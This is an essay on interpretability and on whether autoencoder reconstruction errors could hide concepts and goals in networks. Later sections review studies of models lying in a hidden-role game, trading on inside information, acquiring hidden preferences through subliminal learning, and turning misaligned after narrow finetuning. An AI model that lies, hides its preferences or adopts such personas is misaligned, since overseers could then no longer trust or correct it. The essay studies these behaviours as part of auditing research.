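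Marks, Rager and colleagues found such damage in 2024 when they removed the error nodes from their graphs of features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that the disruption was severe when they removed the nodes from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and milder when they removed them from the outputs of the attention and neuron blocks. This makes sense because an error in the running total affects everything passed on from earlier layers, while a block's output is only one addition to it. The labelled features were therefore not enough to produce the behaviour, but the missing part could have been anything from an unfamiliar concept to small errors in thousands of feature strengths.

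### Rare features

Artificial data provides the clearest evidence that dictionaries miss rare features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on activations made by summing 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types explained 71% of the variance, but the best recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. These features occurred independently of each other, unlike those in real text, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

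*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also provides indirect evidence from a real model. It compared general-purpose dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B with dictionaries trained only on clinical text. On clinical text, the clinical dictionaries left a smaller error, and a linear map could predict less of that error. We would expect this if part of the linearly predictable error consists of medical features too rare in general text for a general-purpose dictionary to learn.

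A rare feature can represent something familiar, such as a coffee shop. Olah inferred the missing features from things that Claude can talk about, so his estimate counts only features that have human names. We can't tell from his estimate how many rare features have no human name.

### Features that are nearly always on

Some entries are active on a large share of tokens, even though the penalty on using many entries discourages this. To find out whether these entries are mistakes, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions of all entries active on more than 10% of tokens from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned hardly any frequently active entries. When they instead removed the directions of the same number of less active entries, the frequent ones appeared again.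 The frequent entries therefore reflect something in the model.

Many of these dense features have simple descriptions. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others promote words that begin with a certain letter. One pair was hard to interpret from the text that activated it, but its activity closely tracked the model's uncertainty about the next token.

The strangest features come in pairs and seem to change meaning from one text to another. In one passage, a pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one feature of a pair and asked a language model whether the resulting text was more like passages where that feature had been active or passages where its partner had. For the pairs with the clearest effects, the comparison was inconclusive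 in only 2–5% of cases when the example passages came from the same text, but in 53–80% when they came from other texts.

No fixed topic would correctly label such a feature. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it has a constant but very abstract meaning. But if it marks whichever topic is current, people have the same device in "the former" and "the latter", which also refer to different things in different texts.

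These features are evidence that language models contain the kind of signal a sparse dictionary tends to leave in its reconstruction error. The features themselves are not dark matter, because the dictionaries found them.

### Circles and curves

Language models do contain circles like the one imagined earlier for the time of day. Engels, Liao and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months in another. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes, they found that copying only the circle's part of an activation from one run of Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B into another run had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. But the presence of a circle isn't proof that a model calculates with it. GPT-2 small has clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly.

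In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues found that a language model represents the number of characters in a line as a position along a curve, which the dictionary's entries divide into short stretches. A dictionary can reconstruct such shapes with little error. If it covers a circle with 12 evenly spaced directions and uses only the nearest one for each point, it misses about 2.3% of the circle's variance. With 24 directions, it misses about 0.6%.

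When several autoencoder features together reconstruct such a shape, their labels can make one ordinary concept look like a collection of unrelated ones. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, words that rhyme more or less closely with "-ore" lie along a curve, with "door" near one end, "car" further along and "wire" at the other end. The post lists 23 autoencoder features that reconstruct the curve. Their automatic labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'", human evolutionary history and the sides of triangles, but none mentions rhyme. Goodfire found the curve with its own method, which the post doesn't explain in detail.

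### Noise and faults that newer methods remove

Gao and colleagues, who measured how much of GPT-4 a dictionary preserves, suggested that activations may also contain something like random noise. Larger dictionaries would hardly reduce the error from such noise. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* quotes exponents from their experiments, which imply that doubling a dictionary cuts the part of the error that shrinks with dictionary size by about 16% for GPT-2 small's activations, but by only 3% for pure noise. Noise is therefore a plausible reason why the error levels off, but these figures don't show how much noise the activations contain.

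Some of the error comes from faults in training that researchers can fix. For example, the dominant direction that can make the variance explained misleading also distorts what an autoencoder learns. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proposes subtracting that direction before training and adding it back exactly afterwards. In Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error in the remaining directions by about a third, to roughly 22% of their variance. In the other models tested, the error fell by only 0.8–4.9%. Engels and colleagues tried to predict a layer's error from the dictionaries of the components that feed into it, and could account for at most about 10% of it.

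### Computation that doesn't consist of features

In a 2024 post, *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questions whether a complete list of features would explain a network at all. He accepts that networks represent many features as directions, but doubts the stronger claim that they represent all or nearly all features this way and that each feature has a meaning people can understand in isolation.

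His argument draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explicit from tacit representation. A spreadsheet cell represents a number explicitly. A system represents something tacitly if it behaves as though it knew it, although no part of the system stores it. For instance, a network with no feature for the rule about how knights move might still move them correctly because many small habits together produce legal moves. Some explanations have to end in tacit representation. If a player consults a mental picture of the board, we still need to explain how the player chooses a move from the picture, and that explanation can't always be another picture.

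Smith's most vivid example of tacit knowledge is AlphaZero. If the program chooses one move over another because a search 200 moves deep gave the first a better average result, the reasons for the choice may not be recorded anywhere. The example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible. It concerns the whole program, since the search runs outside the network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model.

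The argument also weakens Olah's estimate. Claude's ability to answer questions about a street corner implies a feature for that corner only if knowledge always takes the form of features. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape. A large enough dictionary could learn nine entries, one for each combination. It would then look more complete but describe the network less well.

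Smith's view is hard to test because, as a commenter points out, existing methods may not distinguish a network without the right features from one whose features people can't interpret. Smith replies that the strong claim does predict that good enough dictionaries should settle on one set of true features, and that he knows of no evidence for this even in toy models. If Smith is right, a dictionary could reconstruct every activation with no error and still miss the network's tacit knowledge, because that knowledge lies in how the network turns one activation into the next.

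### Which contents could be concepts that people lack

Noise and incorrect feature strengths are not concepts, so the error they cause is not evidence of how alien a network is. Tacit knowledge isn't a concept either, if a concept is a reusable unit of information. People might be unable to explain a behaviour that relies on tacit knowledge, but not because they lack a word for a concept.

The known circles and curves represent familiar things, such as days, months, rhymes and line lengths, so they show a limit of the tool. But a curve could also represent something new. Goodfire says it discovered a previously unknown class of Alzheimer's biomarkers as a curve in a network trained on epigenetic data, which record chemical marks that affect how genes work. If this holds up, the curve would have represented a concept that had no name until someone described it. Unexplained dense features could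 also represent something new.

Rare features are the most likely place to find concepts without a human counterpart, if only because there may be so many rare features. A feature that responds to one token in ten million gives a labeller few examples to learn from, and people may never have needed a word for it. But rarity also makes it hard to tell such a feature from noise. Researchers could start with the autoencoders that Engels and colleagues trained on the reconstruction error. They could take the features with the lowest labelling scores, keep those that change the model's output in a consistent way, and test whether people can learn to recognise them from examples.

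## Whether goals can sit in unlabelled structure

A poorly labelled feature matters most if it helps determine what a system pursues. Suppose a neural network drives a delivery robot. If we damage the part that stores the street map, the robot will take wrong turns, but it will still head for the depot. If we change the part that sets its destination, it will drive somewhere else, whichever street it starts from. Another part might be active whenever the robot turns left without affecting where it goes.

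*Motivation-relevant computation* is internal structure that, when changed, changes which outcomes a system pursues across many situations. In a navigation system, only the part that sets the destination qualifies. The definition doesn't require anyone to describe the outcome, but identifying such structure requires an intervention, because a probe that predicts every left turn might be detecting either the destination or a by-product of the turn. The vectors for AlphaZero's new chess concepts haven't passed such a test.

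### A goal in a maze and plans in a puzzle

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked for goals in a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always near the top-right corner. When they put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the two, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the fork in the route, predicted its choice with 82% accuracy.

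A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 in which the active area followed the cheese around the maze. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze. They also replaced the activity of the 11 channels with activity from a different maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

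The channels therefore influence where the agent goes, but they may represent the cheese's location rather than the goal of reaching it. Editing them could change the location the agent represents while leaving its goal the same. An agent that had learned to avoid cheese would also need to represent its location. Moving the cheese redirected the agent more reliably than editing the channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Mini and colleagues also didn't identify the circuits behind the agent's other goal, going to the top-right corner, even though that goal was obvious from its behaviour and easy to put into words.

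Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Before looking inside the network, they chose two concepts that a planner might use for each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Linear probes predicted both much better from the network's activations than from the board itself. The predicted directions usually formed paths from boxes to targets. By changing the network's representations of these directions, the researchers could get the agent to form and carry out different plans.

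This is causal evidence about the agent's plans rather than its goal. The goal of getting boxes onto targets came from the reward the agent's trainers chose, and Bush and colleagues' two concepts describe how it pursues that goal.

### What a dictionary loses about harmful intent

Language models deal with far more kinds of outcome than a maze agent does, so researchers can't look for one known goal, such as the cheese. They might instead search a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, if it keeps the relevant information. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether it does, using probes that detect whether a user's request to the model Gemma 2 9B has a harmful purpose.

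They made the task harder by disguising some requests. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a text meant to get around a model's safety training, and some harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. They trained the probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

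A linear probe on the activations reached an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. The best single autoencoder feature couldn't separate the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained a plain probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions. This lowered performance by only 0.002 on familiar kinds of requests, but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, or 0.039 with the autoencoder trained on chat data. The 0.048 drop raises the share of wrongly ranked pairs from about 0.1% to about 5%.

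Smith and colleagues say that Gemma may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionary may lack some of the directions involved. The features may also pick up shortcuts that work only on the training data. The post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* mentions a more favourable reading, in which autoencoders faithfully capture the model's own concepts, which differ from the ones people want. That could explain why no single feature matches "harmful intent", but not why the reconstructions lose information, because an accurate reconstruction would preserve it however the features divided it up.

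The comparison slightly understates what autoencoders can do. One autoencoder feature responded to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The researchers corrected the data, which helped the plain probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. They also compared probes on many datasets, and autoencoder probes seldom performed best.

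Harmful intent is also a property of the user's request, not a motive of the model. Still, the result is a problem for an auditor looking for motives, because the plain probe worked better and she can't train one for a goal she hasn't thought of. She could use the autoencoder without naming the goal first, but it may lose the information she is looking for.

### Features labelled "deception"

The labels on a dictionary's features can also be misleading. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether features labelled as deception switch on when a model lies. They adapted a game in which players secretly belong to rival parties. They gave each language model an invented record of the game and the role of a hidden leader. The other players then demanded to know the model's party, and an honest answer would probably have lost it the game. All 38 models lied at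 least once, although some had as few as two trials.

In Gemma 2, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies. Only a feature labelled as secrecy in interactions was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, but none of the adjustments stopped the model from lying. Turning down a banana feature by the same method did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

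The labels may have accurately described features that respond to passages *about* betrayal, which needn't be active when a model writes a lie. Lying is also the expected move in this game, so the model may have just been continuing a story in character. When one feature was suppressed, others may have compensated for it.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored labels. They gave models 149 prompts that tempted them to trade on inside information, and the overall pattern of autoencoder activations separated trades from refusals. The unlabelled activations may therefore contain a signal about motives. However, some of the most distinctive features were about financial transactions and code for executing trades, so the patterns may only reflect differences in the prompts' wording. The activations of a small Llama model also separated the cases, even though the responses seem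 to have come from a much larger model. The researchers didn't change the activations to see whether the trading stopped, so the result is a correlation, like the one between left turns and activity in part of the robot.

### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a preference from text that never mentions it, an effect they called *subliminal learning*. If labels are unreliable, an auditor who instead reads the text a model learned from may therefore still miss such a preference.

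Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. In the original number experiments, such filters removed 23–38% of the data, according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026). The researchers then train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names cats more often than it did before training.

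The lists contain a statistical trace of the preference, though nobody who read them would learn anything about cats. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, counted how often each number came first in the answers of teachers with a preference. They then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in small Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo models. Someone who compared the frequencies with those from an ordinary model could notice a difference without knowing that it had to do with an animal.

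Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that the teacher and student had to share a starting point, meaning the random weights from which their training began. Tang and colleagues have since found weaker transfer without this. They compared students with controls that had trained on lists from models without the preference:

| Pythia teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
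|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the last row has far more successes than expected by chance. A shared starting point therefore makes transfer much stronger, but it isn't necessary.

It is less clear that the student acquires a goal. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. When given the system prompt used in its training (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), the student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%. A preference that nearly disappears when the instructions change does not guide behaviour across situations. Nief and colleagues attribute the whole effect to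 LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the network fixed. But Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all the weights of a small model, so LoRA can't be the full explanation.

The student may also acquire only a concept. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that earlier studies used teachers that liked the target animal, so they can't distinguish a student that likes owls from one in which the concept of an owl is simply more active. A teacher that hates owls could help separate the two cases. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so the teacher's instruction isn't always the right label for what the student learned.

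Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how an instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's activations on average. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in a similar direction. When they restored the original model's values along the student's new direction, more than half of the effect disappeared.

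The researchers also steered teacher models along random directions that had no apparent meaning. Student models trained on the numbers these teachers generated shifted in the same direction, but showed no recognisable trait. Models can therefore pass on internal changes that nobody has a word for. This suggests that a meaningful direction without a name could spread the same way, although a random direction isn't a concept, let alone a goal.

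A preference that people have a word for can be easy to detect in a model's activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues compared the activations of a student model that had a preference for cats with those of the original model on random web text. They averaged the differences over the first few tokens and converted the result into words, which included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A language model given only such results correctly identified the student's preference for cats. *Diff Mining* (2026) found "kitten" and "furry" by comparing the output probabilities of the student and the original model.

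Both methods rely on existing words, so they might not reveal a preference without a name. Minder and colleagues also tested only one model with a subliminal preference. In their other experiments, the traces faded when they mixed unrelated text into the training data, and ordinary chat training left few or none. An auditor who found no trace in a commercial model could therefore conclude very little.

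### Persona features

OpenAI researchers had more success by testing what features do before naming them. They were studying *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same result by training the model on bad advice. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

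Wang and colleagues compared the activity of 2.1 million autoencoder features before and after such training, on 44 questions that tend to bring out the misbehaviour. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen, strengthened each one in the original GPT-4o, and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers. Weakening these ten made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers looked at what activates the ten features only after these tests.

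The most effective feature, called the "toxic persona", responds to the speech of morally questionable characters. Six others relate to sarcasm or similar styles, such as scathing reviews. The remaining three are labelled "conflict in fiction", "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative". An auditor searching the labels for "harm" or "deception" would have missed all three, and the second barely describes anything. This is direct evidence that a feature can influence harmful behaviour even when its label looks harmless.

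The toxic persona comes closer to computation relevant to motivation than anything else found in these language models, because changing it alters answers about health, money, power and many other topics. But the experiment measured only the model's replies to single questions, and a model that plays a comic villain in conversation may not pursue a villain's aims through a long task.

Measuring features can also reveal a problem early. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Wang and colleagues warn that theirs was a fairly easy case, since they already knew about the misbehaviour and had questions that elicited it. When they used only the training data to find features whose activity had risen, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features still ranked among the top 100. They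 don't know whether they could have picked out the important features without knowing what kind of behaviour to look for.

### Why the goals found so far have names

None of these experiments has shown a goal without a human counterpart. The maze agent goes to the cheese or the corner, the Sokoban agent pushes boxes onto targets, and GPT-4o can take on the character of a villain. Goals inside networks may tend to be human-like, or researchers may have found only the kinds of goals they were looking for.

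There is good reason to expect language models to have human-like goals. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four other models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports extracting the relevant directions before any misaligned model existed. If models learn characters from human stories during initial training, and later training only strengthens them, we should be able to recognise their motives.

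This explanation doesn't cover goals that a system learns from rewards. People designed the maze and Sokoban tasks, so the intended goals had names from the start. The maze agent's habit of going to the corner was unintended but easy to notice, because anyone can watch an agent move through a maze. Unintended goals in more complicated settings may be harder to recognise.

The search methods also favoured goals with names. Mini and colleagues looked for channels that followed the cheese. Bush and colleagues chose their concepts before they trained any probes. Wang and colleagues didn't choose labels in advance, but they selected features by a score for malicious, illegal or unethical answers. If one of their 1,000 candidates had made GPT-4o consistently favour plans with some property that people have no word for, it would have scored zero and been dropped unless those plans also looked malicious.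 Since every search would probably have missed such a goal, the lack of examples is only weak evidence that none exist.

A search could instead start by testing whether a feature consistently changes a model's choices. Researchers could ask a model to choose between the plans in each of 1,000 pairs, then repeat this with the feature strengthened. Suppose 200 choices change, and nearly all of them change in the same way when the researchers reword the plans or swap their order. The feature then has a stable effect on what the model prefers, even if nobody can say what the newly preferred plans have in common. Researchers would still have to test whether the model also acts on this preference in longer tasks.

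People could then study some of the changed choices and try to predict the rest, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves. Unless researchers happened to include the right kind of choice, this search would still miss a goal that affects one decision in 100,000, as average completeness scores do.
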